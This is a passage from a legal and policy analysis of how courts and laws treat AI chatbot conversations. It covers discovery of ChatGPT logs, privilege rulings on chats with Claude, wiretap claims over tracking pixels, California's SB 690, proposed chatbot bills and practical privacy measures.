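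Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), he thought three safeguards adequately protected users: cutting the sample from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details and keeping the protective order in place. He distinguished *Rajaratnam* because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) explains that their privacy interests were therefore weaker than those of people whose calls were secretly recorded.

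Stein could overturn Wang's rulings only if she had made a clear error or misapplied the law. He found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Because he reviewed the rulings only for such errors, another judge could weigh users' privacy more heavily without contradicting him.

The lawyers Bloomberg Law interviewed had little sympathy for OpenAI. Ryan Kriger, who used to work on privacy at the Federal Trade Commission, said that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data. He also said he couldn't imagine the publishers' lawyers trying to identify anyone. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern a "pretext" for withholding evidence. It may have been, but the concern was still reasonable for the millions of conversations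 unrelated to the news.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in California has gone further and ordered that one person's ChatGPT conversations be made public, with no protective order to limit who reads them. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The defendants fought to keep the shooter's logs secret. Owen (2026) reported the ruling on 5 December in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*. Very few people's chats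 will ever matter this much to a court.

### OpenAI's two positions

In New York, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT conversations were too private for a few lawyers to read, even with names removed. In the Couture case, MediaPost reported, OpenAI argues that users agreed to let third parties receive their prompts.

These positions do not directly contradict each other. A patient can let a clinic send her blood to a laboratory and still object when a newspaper asks for the results. Likewise, ChatGPT users could have accepted that OpenAI's vendors would handle their prompts without accepting that the *Times* would.

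The positions are much harder to reconcile on anonymity. OpenAI told Stein that removing names and contact details was not enough, but the titles in Couture's case allegedly reached Meta with a Facebook ID attached. The AOL example is especially awkward for OpenAI because a search query is about as short as a ChatGPT title.

The publishers' lawyers received far more text than Meta or Google allegedly did, but could use it only for the lawsuit. Couture alleges that Meta and Google added the titles to their advertising data.

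Judges can sometimes stop a company from reversing an argument that won it an earlier case. That rule probably won't help Couture, since OpenAI lost its argument in New York, but her lawyers can still quote the briefs it filed there.

OpenAI can quote Stein in reply, since he stressed that users disclosed their chats voluntarily, but this argument is weak. People on a phone call also speak to each other voluntarily, and wiretap law still protects the call from outsiders. Stein was also contrasting ChatGPT users with people whose conversations someone had secretly intercepted, which is what Couture says happened to hers.

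### A defendant's chats with Claude

Federal prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude, without his lawyers suggesting it, to write reports about how he might defend himself. He typed in some things his lawyers had told him and later shared the reports with them. When the FBI searched his home in November 2025, agents took about 31 documents recording these chats.

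Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers from disclosure. Judge Jed Rakoff, who had also written the *Popa* opinion about the pet shop, ruled against him on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, thought he was the first judge in the country to face the question.

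The simplest reason was that Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not used it to obtain legal advice, partly because Claude tells users it can't give any. He considered this a harder question, and suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent.

Rakoff's remaining reason matters more for Couture. He held that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained Claude on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He cited Stein's order for the view that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a company that keeps them in the normal course of business. That seems to go further than Stein, who reportedly called users' interests weaker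 than those of wiretapped callers rather than insubstantial.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. He ruled that it did not cover the documents because Heppner had written them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

### Judges who disagreed

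Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) compares Rakoff's ruling with two others from early 2026, both in cases where people sued for employment discrimination without a lawyer.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the defendants asked a magistrate judge in Michigan to make the plaintiff hand over material showing how she had used AI in the case. The judge refused, holding that the material was protected work product and that the plaintiff had not given up that protection by using ChatGPT. The judge reasoned that such programs are "tools, not persons", and that a litigant loses the protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to get it to an opponent.

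In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court agreed that work-product protection can apply to people who represent themselves, and that a company's access to data does not automatically end that protection. The court still required the plaintiff to reveal which AI tool he used. It also barred both sides from entering confidential information into an AI service unless a contract forbade the provider to train on the information or disclose it to third parties.

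The three rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Heppner was a criminal defendant with lawyers and the other two were civil plaintiffs without them. None of the judges decided what happens when someone with a lawyer uses a chatbot independently in a civil case. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) criticises commentators for suggesting that using AI on a legal matter automatically waives privilege.

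Judges still disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot amounts to telling a third party. Rakoff thought it did. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, an article from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, defends him, arguing that a chatbot is more like someone the user is talking to than a piece of equipment. The judges in Michigan and Colorado treated chatbots more like word processors. Their view is better for Couture, because people don't ordinarily expect a word processor to share what they are writing about with an advertiser.

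### "Not privileged" does not mean "free to intercept"

Privilege rules limit whether a court can obtain a conversation as evidence, while wiretap laws limit whether an outsider can listen to it without permission. Most conversations aren't privileged but are still protected from eavesdropping. If a man tells a friend on the phone that he is bankrupt, a court can make the friend testify about it, but a marketing company can't legally tap the line to find out.

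Prosecutors obtained Heppner's documents with a search warrant, which his lawyers did not challenge. Rakoff had no reason to consider whether Anthropic could have sent the chats to Meta. Courts also read privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence out of a case, a concern that doesn't arise when someone sues over eavesdropping. For the same reason, the proposals for a new AI privilege would not by themselves decide a case like Couture's.

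OpenAI could still use Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality against Couture's section 632 and invasion-of-privacy claims, which depend on what users could reasonably expect. It could argue that anyone who accepts a policy allowing disclosure to third parties has no reason to expect secrecy. Couture would answer that a warning about regulators and lawsuits doesn't cover advertisers. Rakoff's decision doesn't bind Judge Huff, who would have to read OpenAI's policy rather than Anthropic's.

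### The pizza order

The most useful ruling for Couture is *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, a case brought by a woman who had phoned Domino's to place an order. She alleged that the call went through the servers of ConverseNow, which supplies restaurants with AI voice assistants, and that the company recorded her name, address and credit card details without her consent. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes the ruling.

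ConverseNow asked Judge Susan Illston to dismiss the case, arguing that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms." In August 2025 she called the argument "flippant" and let the claims under sections 631 and 632 continue. The caller had given personal and financial details along with her order, so the call could plausibly count as confidential under section 632.

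This helps Couture because the claim survived even though the subject was mundane. But it survived because of details the caller gave during the conversation, whereas the identifiers in Couture's case came from cookies and her account. A claim based on a football question linked to a Facebook ID is therefore weaker than one based on a pizza order that included a credit card number.

On section 631, Illston asked whether ConverseNow was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. The plaintiff alleged that ConverseNow used recordings to improve its AI, so it was plausibly an outsider rather than an extension of Domino's. Couture similarly alleges that Meta and Google used titles for their own advertising businesses. It helps her that Meta is clearly not part of OpenAI, but she also faces the difficulty of holding OpenAI responsible for what Meta did.

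Illston also found it plausible that ConverseNow acted intentionally, because the company had designed its system to capture and analyse calls. But she was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and her reasoning fits the Meta Pixel less well because the pixel collects page titles by default.

### Google's Gemini

In *Thele v. Google*, two users alleged that Google had switched on its Gemini AI in Gmail, Chat and Meet without asking them, and that this let it track their private communications. Google had previously asked users to opt in. The data included people's email, so it could have been extremely sensitive.

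Judge Noel Wise dismissed the consumer suit against Google over Gemini data tracking on 7 July 2026 for lack of standing. She wrote that the plaintiffs "have not alleged that their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking", according to Citizen Digital's *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*. Inside Class Actions concludes from the decision that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool actually did, not just what it could do.

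MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reports that Wise also found that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an order against Google. She gave them 21 days to amend the complaint. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* attributes the dismissal to a lack of specifics about what data Google had accessed and what harm might follow.

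Couture is in a better position than the Gemini plaintiffs because her lawyers recorded an actual title leaving ChatGPT. But the May complaint doesn't tie that recording to her, so OpenAI could quote Wise's sentence almost word for word.

### Two suits without a ruling

The Perplexity suit, filed on 31 March 2026 over conversations that included requests for legal and financial advice, was the closest to Couture's. The plaintiff sued Meta and Google as recipients, as well as Perplexity itself. But he dropped the case before a judge decided whether his claims were valid, and there seems to be no public report of him suing again.

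The September 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns human review rather than tracking code. It alleges that outside workers review millions of chats, Law360 reported. There is no reported ruling on it either.

If those allegations are true, the reviewers saw far more than a title. Nobody would need to argue about whether they had "read" the messages, which has been a problem for plaintiffs suing over Meta's automated systems. But OpenAI has a better answer to this suit than to Couture's in one respect, because contractors who check conversations on its behalf are probably working for OpenAI alone, and a judge could treat them as part of the company. It would also be hard to show that they intercepted anything in transit if they read the chats only after the conversation had ended.

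### What the rulings have in common

| Case | Conversations at issue | What a judge has decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI copyright litigation | 20 million ChatGPT logs, later 88 million more | **Ruling:** OpenAI must give them to the plaintiffs |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | One person's ChatGPT logs | **Ruling:** the logs must be made public |
| *Heppner* | About 31 documents of chats with Claude | **Ruling:** neither privileged nor protected work product |
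| *Warner* and *Morgan* | AI material made by people without lawyers | **Rulings:** work product protection can apply |
| *ConverseNow* | Phone orders with names, addresses and card details | **Ruling on the allegations only:** the claims may proceed |
| *Thele v. Google* | Email, chats and video meetings | **Ruling on the allegations only:** dismissed, with permission to amend |
| Perplexity | Conversations about law and money | **Allegations only:** withdrawn |
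| Human review of ChatGPT | Millions of conversations | **Allegations only:** no reported ruling |

Privacy has been a weak defence when a court needs chats as evidence. Stein and Wang considered users' privacy, but they limited who could read the logs instead of letting OpenAI withhold them. No court had imposed such limits on Meta and Google when they allegedly received titles from ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't treat the New York orders as approval of what Couture alleges.

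Courts have ruled far less often on companies that collect AI conversations for themselves. Judge Freeman's decision about Grok's terms concerned only where the plaintiff could sue. The other two rulings, *ConverseNow* and *Thele*, differ mostly in how specific the plaintiffs' claims were. The pizza customer in *ConverseNow* could say exactly which of her details the company had recorded, while the Gemini users in *Thele* could not say that Google had accessed any of theirs. Couture's claims are less specific than the pizza customer's but more specific than the Gemini users'.

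## Which laws and product choices protect conversations with AI assistants?

American law protects health information mainly according to who holds it. A clinic generally can't tell Meta about an illness without the patient's authorisation, but most of the rules that stop the clinic don't apply to ChatGPT. California's main change in 2026, SB 690, made it harder to sue over website trackers, but it doesn't affect the claims in Couture's May complaint. OpenAI could have prevented most of the alleged disclosure by keeping advertising code off its chat pages.

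### The same sentence under six laws

If the woman in the invented example tells a clinic, "I found a lump in my left breast last week," HIPAA limits what the clinic may do with that information. HIPAA generally doesn't apply if she types the same message into ChatGPT, because OpenAI isn't her doctor, hospital or insurer. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that HIPAA covers only certain information held by certain organisations. It could apply if her clinic supplied the chatbot, since HIPAA also binds companies that handle patients' data on a clinic's behalf.

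The FTC can act against companies outside HIPAA that treat people unfairly or mislead them, as it did against BetterHelp. OpenAI's April email about marketing partners would be an obvious place to start, since researchers saw titles going to Meta in May. But users can't sue under the FTC's statute, so this protection depends on the agency deciding to bring a case.

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act covers doctors, insurers and some software. A company can count as a healthcare provider under the act if it offers an app designed to store medical records or help people manage an illness. A general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't qualify, but a feature for linking medical records might.

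The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers OpenAI, but users have to act to get much of its protection. They can tell a company to stop selling their data or sharing it for advertising, and can limit how it uses sensitive information. If they do nothing, the company may generally keep doing so. According to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, people have to opt out for sensitive data just as they do for any other kind.

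The CCPA's right to limit the use of sensitive data has an exception for data that a company doesn't use to infer characteristics about people. That is probably why OpenAI promises in its privacy policy not to use sensitive data this way. Individuals can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023 to cover health information that HIPAA misses, comes closest to closing the gap. The act covers information showing that someone is seeking care, so a title such as "Breast Lump Scan Options", sent with a Facebook ID, would probably count as health data. A company generally needs a person's consent to share such data, unless the sharing is necessary to provide what she asked for. Accepting broad terms of use doesn't count as consent, so OpenAI's argument that users accepted its policy would be much weaker under the act. But Couture lives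 in San Diego, and anyone suing under the act must show an injury to their business or property, which is difficult when the harm is embarrassment.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category. Any company that processes it, whether a clinic or a chatbot provider, needs explicit consent or another specific justification.

| Law | Does it protect the sentence typed into ChatGPT? | Who can enforce it? |
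|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Generally not | Government only |
| FTC's general powers | If OpenAI misled users or treated them unfairly | The FTC |
| Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Probably not in a general chatbot | Patients and the state |
| CCPA | Partly, mostly if the user opts out | The state, with a narrow exception for data breaches |
| My Health My Data Act | Probably, in Washington | The state, and people with a qualifying injury |
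| GDPR | Yes, in Europe | Regulators and individuals |

A Californian like Couture can therefore sue only under wiretap law and general privacy law. Neither was written with chatbots in mind, and California's legislature spent much of 2026 arguing about wiretap law.

### What SB 690 changed

The original version of SB 690 would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from the main parts of California's wiretap act (CIPA), including sections 631 and 632, on which Couture relies. The CCPA's list of business purposes includes analytics and some kinds of advertising, so OpenAI could have used that exemption as a defence to both counts, at least for Google Analytics.

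The bill's supporters had a real grievance about lawsuits over business websites. *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a family solar-panel business sued for more than $35,000 over its website. The bill's sponsors said the number of such suits against California businesses had grown from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 about 18 months later. But Meta, Google and Amazon also backed the bill, and privacy groups, including the ACLU, opposed it as a gift to large technology companies.

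Legislators narrowed SB 690 in July 2026 so that it would change only the rules on pen registers, devices that record addressing information but not contents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), the official analysis, called the original bill "too blunt". It said that suits under the pen register section often concern the ordinary running of a website, while suits under sections 631 and 632 often involve "highly offensive intrusions". The bill's author, Senator Anna Caballero, agreed to the narrower version.

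Governor Gavin Newsom signed that version on 30 September. CalMatters' *SB 690* (2026) lists it as Chapter 976 of the year's statutes. Individuals can no longer sue over pen registers on websites and apps, although the state attorney general can. The final law leaves the wiretapping section unchanged, although news coverage can suggest otherwise. The summary above Ortiz's article, for example, describes a bill that "promises to stop abusive wiretapping suits". WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains that people can still sue if a tracker collected the contents of their communications, or under federal wiretap law.

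Couture's May complaint has no pen register claim, so SB 690 doesn't affect her existing claims. But if Judge Huff decides that a ChatGPT title isn't "contents", Couture can no longer amend her complaint to call it addressing information instead. More suits will now depend on what counts as "contents". In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) expect lawyers to rewrite pending pen register claims as section 631 claims, which are harder to plead.

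The effect on the tax-preparation case is less certain. SB 690 applies retroactively to claims in lawsuits begun within two years before it takes effect. Pan and colleagues instead describe it as applying to claims filed after 1 January 2025. The tax filers added their pen register claim in May 2025 to litigation that began in 2022, so under the statute's wording they may be able to keep it.

Newsom may seek further changes to CIPA. When he signed the bill, he wrote that the law contains other old provisions "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants". Pan and colleagues read this as a reference to section 631. An attempt to amend that section stalled in 2025.

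### Bills on sensitive data and chatbots

Another California bill, AB 1542, would have helped users more. It would have banned companies from selling sensitive personal information, including health information, to third parties or sharing it with them, with some exceptions. Users wouldn't have needed to opt out. Consumer Reports, which co-sponsored the bill, said California would be joining states such as Connecticut, Maryland and Oregon. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

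AB 1542 would have suited hospital websites better than ChatGPT. To comply, OpenAI would have had to work out which conversation titles were sensitive or, far more easily, stop sending any titles to advertising companies.

Legislators have also written bills specifically about chatbots, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 of them in 37 states. They focus mainly on children, companion chatbots and self-harm, but some deal with advertising. The Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) notes proposals to ban companies from selling chat logs or using what people type for advertising.

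Utah's HB 452 already restricts sharing chat logs for advertising and showing ads in chats, according to Gluck and Fryc's (2026) tracker. But the law covers mental health chatbots, so it probably doesn't protect someone who uses a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT as a therapist. Washington's new chatbot law lets individuals sue in the same way as under the My Health My Data Act, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

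The bill in Congress that bears most directly on Couture's complaint is the *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), which Representative Valerie Foushee introduced in the House in July. It would bar chatbot companies from using someone's chat log to choose or customise advertisements for that person, selling the log, or keeping it for more than five years unless the law required it. The bill defines a "chat log" to include anything the chatbot generates, so a conversation title would probably count. Users could sue for up to $10,000 per violation of these rules.

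The bill also defines consent strictly. Where it requires consent, as it does for training on adults' chats, the company would have to ask in a separate notice and make refusing at least as easy as agreeing. Accepting general terms of use wouldn't count as consent.

Even this bill has a gap. It restricts advertising uses and sales by the chatbot company, but its main list of prohibitions doesn't plainly forbid giving a title to another company for free. Couture's lawyers don't allege any payment from Meta or Google, so a court would have to decide whether sending titles through a free advertising tool amounted to selling them or using them to advertise.

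The bill would also forbid chatbot companies from telling users that their chats are confidential, since the companies would still have to hand over chats when the government had a wiretap-style warrant.

In August, Gluck and Fryc listed three federal bills that had advanced, and Foushee's wasn't among them. The House had passed the KIDS Act, while the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act had cleared Senate committees.

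### The argument over an "AI privilege"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants stronger legal protection for chats. In July 2025 he said people use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, and called it "very screwed up" that OpenAI might have to produce those conversations in a lawsuit, according to Quartz. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that conversations with AI need the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, and that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for it. He accepted some exceptions, such as letting staff review threats to someone's life.

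His supporters argue that people need to speak freely to get useful help, and that many who turn to a chatbot can't afford a therapist or lawyer. They can already point to cases like *United States v. Kim*, in which prosecutors were defending a warrant for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts in June 2026 (Roth and Wexler, *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, 2026). Some lawyers think existing privilege law already protects certain chats, because they see a chatbot as a tool like a notepad.

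*Against an AI Privilege*, by the law professor Ira Robbins, argues against a new legal privilege for chatbot conversations because courts protect relationships with people who owe a duty of secrecy. Lawyers can lose their licences for betraying a client, a penalty that can't apply to a chatbot. Robbins notes that calculators do some of an accountant's work, yet nobody has proposed a privilege for using them. Courts can also order people to produce their diaries, which can be as intimate as any chat. He worries that, with a privilege in place, people would run incriminating material through a chatbot to hide it.

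Robbins doubts that a privilege would make people more candid, because they already tell chatbots so much without one. OpenAI's usage figures support his point about how much people already share, but can't show how many hold back or how many would stop confiding if they knew a court could read their chats.

A privilege would keep chats out of court, but it would not stop OpenAI from sending titles to Meta, which is the problem in Couture's case. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that it is hard to justify hiding chats from judges while the AI company can examine them for advertising. A credible privilege might require companies to give up that access.

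The protections Robbins would accept are closer to what Couture needs. He suggests laws that limit how companies use and disclose sensitive chats, with short default retention periods, opt-in consent for training and controls over vendors. He also suggests that regulators penalise companies that falsely call chats confidential. This approach seems better because it covers everyday disclosures as well as the rare chat that ends up in evidence.

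Altman's request can also fairly be read to include a duty of secrecy outside court, since doctors owe their patients that too. If OpenAI had the same duty, it would have needed the user's specific permission before telling Meta about her breast lump. OpenAI now argues in court that her acceptance of a general privacy policy was enough.

### What OpenAI could have changed

The simplest fix was to keep third-party advertising and analytics code off the pages where people chat. OpenAI could still have used the Meta Pixel on its marketing pages to measure whether its advertisements worked. It would also have had to remove Google's code from the login and sign-up pages because, according to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that Google collected users' hashed email addresses when they signed up or logged in.

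A generic tab title would have been a smaller change. If every tab had read "ChatGPT", Meta would have learned that a particular Facebook user was using ChatGPT, but not that she was worried about a lump. Users with several chats open would have found it slightly harder to tell the tabs apart.

This might not have been enough on its own. The Meta Pixel can also collect the text of buttons that people click, as it did at Ramsey SmartTax. ChatGPT lists past conversations by title in a sidebar, so clicking one might have disclosed its title anyway. No test of ChatGPT has shown this, but the possibility is a reason to prefer removing the code.

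| Measure | Would it have stopped the alleged disclosure of titles? | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No third-party trackers on chat pages | Yes, from the browser | Anything OpenAI forwards from its own servers |
| Generic tab titles | Mostly | Identifiers, and the fact that the person uses ChatGPT |
| A separate health section | Only for chats held there, and only without trackers | Health questions asked in ordinary chats |
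| Temporary chats | Possibly | Copies that the company keeps for a time |
| Shorter retention | No | Whatever had already reached Meta or Google |
| Encrypted processing | No | The title on the user's own screen |

OpenAI presents ChatGPT Health as a separate space for health conversations. This separation makes stronger promises easier to keep, and it may bring the feature under California's medical confidentiality law, which covers software designed to manage medical information. But it also creates a risk that ordinary ChatGPT doesn't have. If a tracker ran on a page that people visit only to discuss their health, the page's address alone would reveal something, as logging in to a patient portal does. The separate space also doesn't help the woman with the lump if she types her question into ordinary ChatGPT, as she probably would.

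Temporary chats might well have avoided the disclosure, but the published tests don't cover this. Some chatbots leaked a chat's title when the user reopened it, and a temporary chat can't be reopened later. It also has less need of a title because it doesn't appear in the user's history.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity all offered some kind of temporary or incognito chat by late 2025. They kept copies for different periods, generally up to 30 days for OpenAI and up to 72 hours for Google. These terms change often, so users should check the current ones. Turning off model training, another common setting, wouldn't have affected the trackers.

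Shorter retention periods reduce the number of conversations a company can hand over in a lawsuit. OpenAI could hand over 20 million logs in the copyright case because it had kept tens of billions. One person Bloomberg Law interviewed about that dispute called retention a big part of data minimisation, which means holding no more data than a company needs. But if a conversation title is sent to Meta within seconds, even quick deletion of OpenAI's own copy can't undo the sharing.

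Encryption has a similar limit, because a tracking pixel runs in the user's browser, where the chat's title has to be unencrypted for the user to read it. The International Center for Law & Economics describes systems that process a chat in an isolated part of a computer, so that the provider never sees the readable text and can't be forced to produce it. Altman has said that OpenAI is developing features to keep data private even from its own employees. These would be valuable protections against courts and curious staff, but they wouldn't keep the title from a tracking pixel.

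### Advertising inside ChatGPT

OpenAI opened its Ads Manager to all US businesses on 5 May 2026, eight days before Couture sued, letting them buy advertisements in ChatGPT without going through a salesperson. PPC Land reports that Adobe, the advertising companies Criteo and StackAdapt, and others had joined the advertising pilot by then.

OpenAI describes its advertising as contextual, meaning it matches ads to the conversation rather than to a profile of the user's past behaviour. Its privacy principles prohibit selling conversation data to advertisers, according to PPC Land. Couture's complaint concerns code from Meta and Google, and she doesn't allege that OpenAI's own advertisers received any titles.

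Contextual advertising is less intrusive than building profiles, but OpenAI's software still has to identify what a conversation is about. Advertisers can also learn about users without anyone selling data. Suppose a screening clinic pays for its advertisement to appear in chats about breast lumps. If a woman clicks on it and books an appointment, the clinic can guess what she was discussing, even though OpenAI told it nothing about her. OpenAI could prevent this by not showing advertisements in conversations about health.

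Advertisers also want proof that their ads led to sales. Under the April privacy policy, OpenAI may receive data from them about what people bought. The better OpenAI can connect those purchases to ChatGPT users, the more it can charge for ads, so it has a reason to collect more data about its users.

However, OpenAI now competes with Meta and Google for advertising, which gives it a commercial reason not to share its users' topics with them. This may protect users less from OpenAI than from Meta, because a company that earns money from its own ads has reasons to keep chats longer and study them more closely. A test for third-party trackers would not detect either practice.

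### What users can do

OpenAI seems to have removed the trackers from ChatGPT in May, so for now these precautions matter more on other chatbots.

The most useful step is to block third-party trackers, with a browser extension or the protection built into browsers such as Firefox and Safari. If the browser never contacts Meta, it can't send Meta a title or a cookie. Blocking won't stop a chatbot company from forwarding data from its own servers.

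Logging out of Facebook and Google doesn't fully protect users, because some of the cookies still identify the browser and Google could match the hashed email address from the ChatGPT account. Using a separate browser for chatbots, and never logging in to Facebook or Google there, keeps most of the cookies from identifying the user but doesn't prevent the email match.

Free ChatGPT users can also turn off marketing sharing, but that might not have stopped the titles from being shared, because OpenAI doesn't list titles among the data it shares.

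Californians will soon have an easier way to opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. From 1 January 2027, browsers must let users send every site they visit a signal not to sell or share their data, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. The signal is a legal instruction and doesn't block anything itself, so it works only if the site complies. In August, the legislature also passed AB 2561, which would stop apps from reversing a privacy setting without the user's consent, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

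None of these steps keeps a conversation from the chatbot company, or from a court that orders the company to produce it. For that, a user can leave out identifying details, delete old chats, or run a smaller model on her own computer, though a court may still be able to get the copy stored there.
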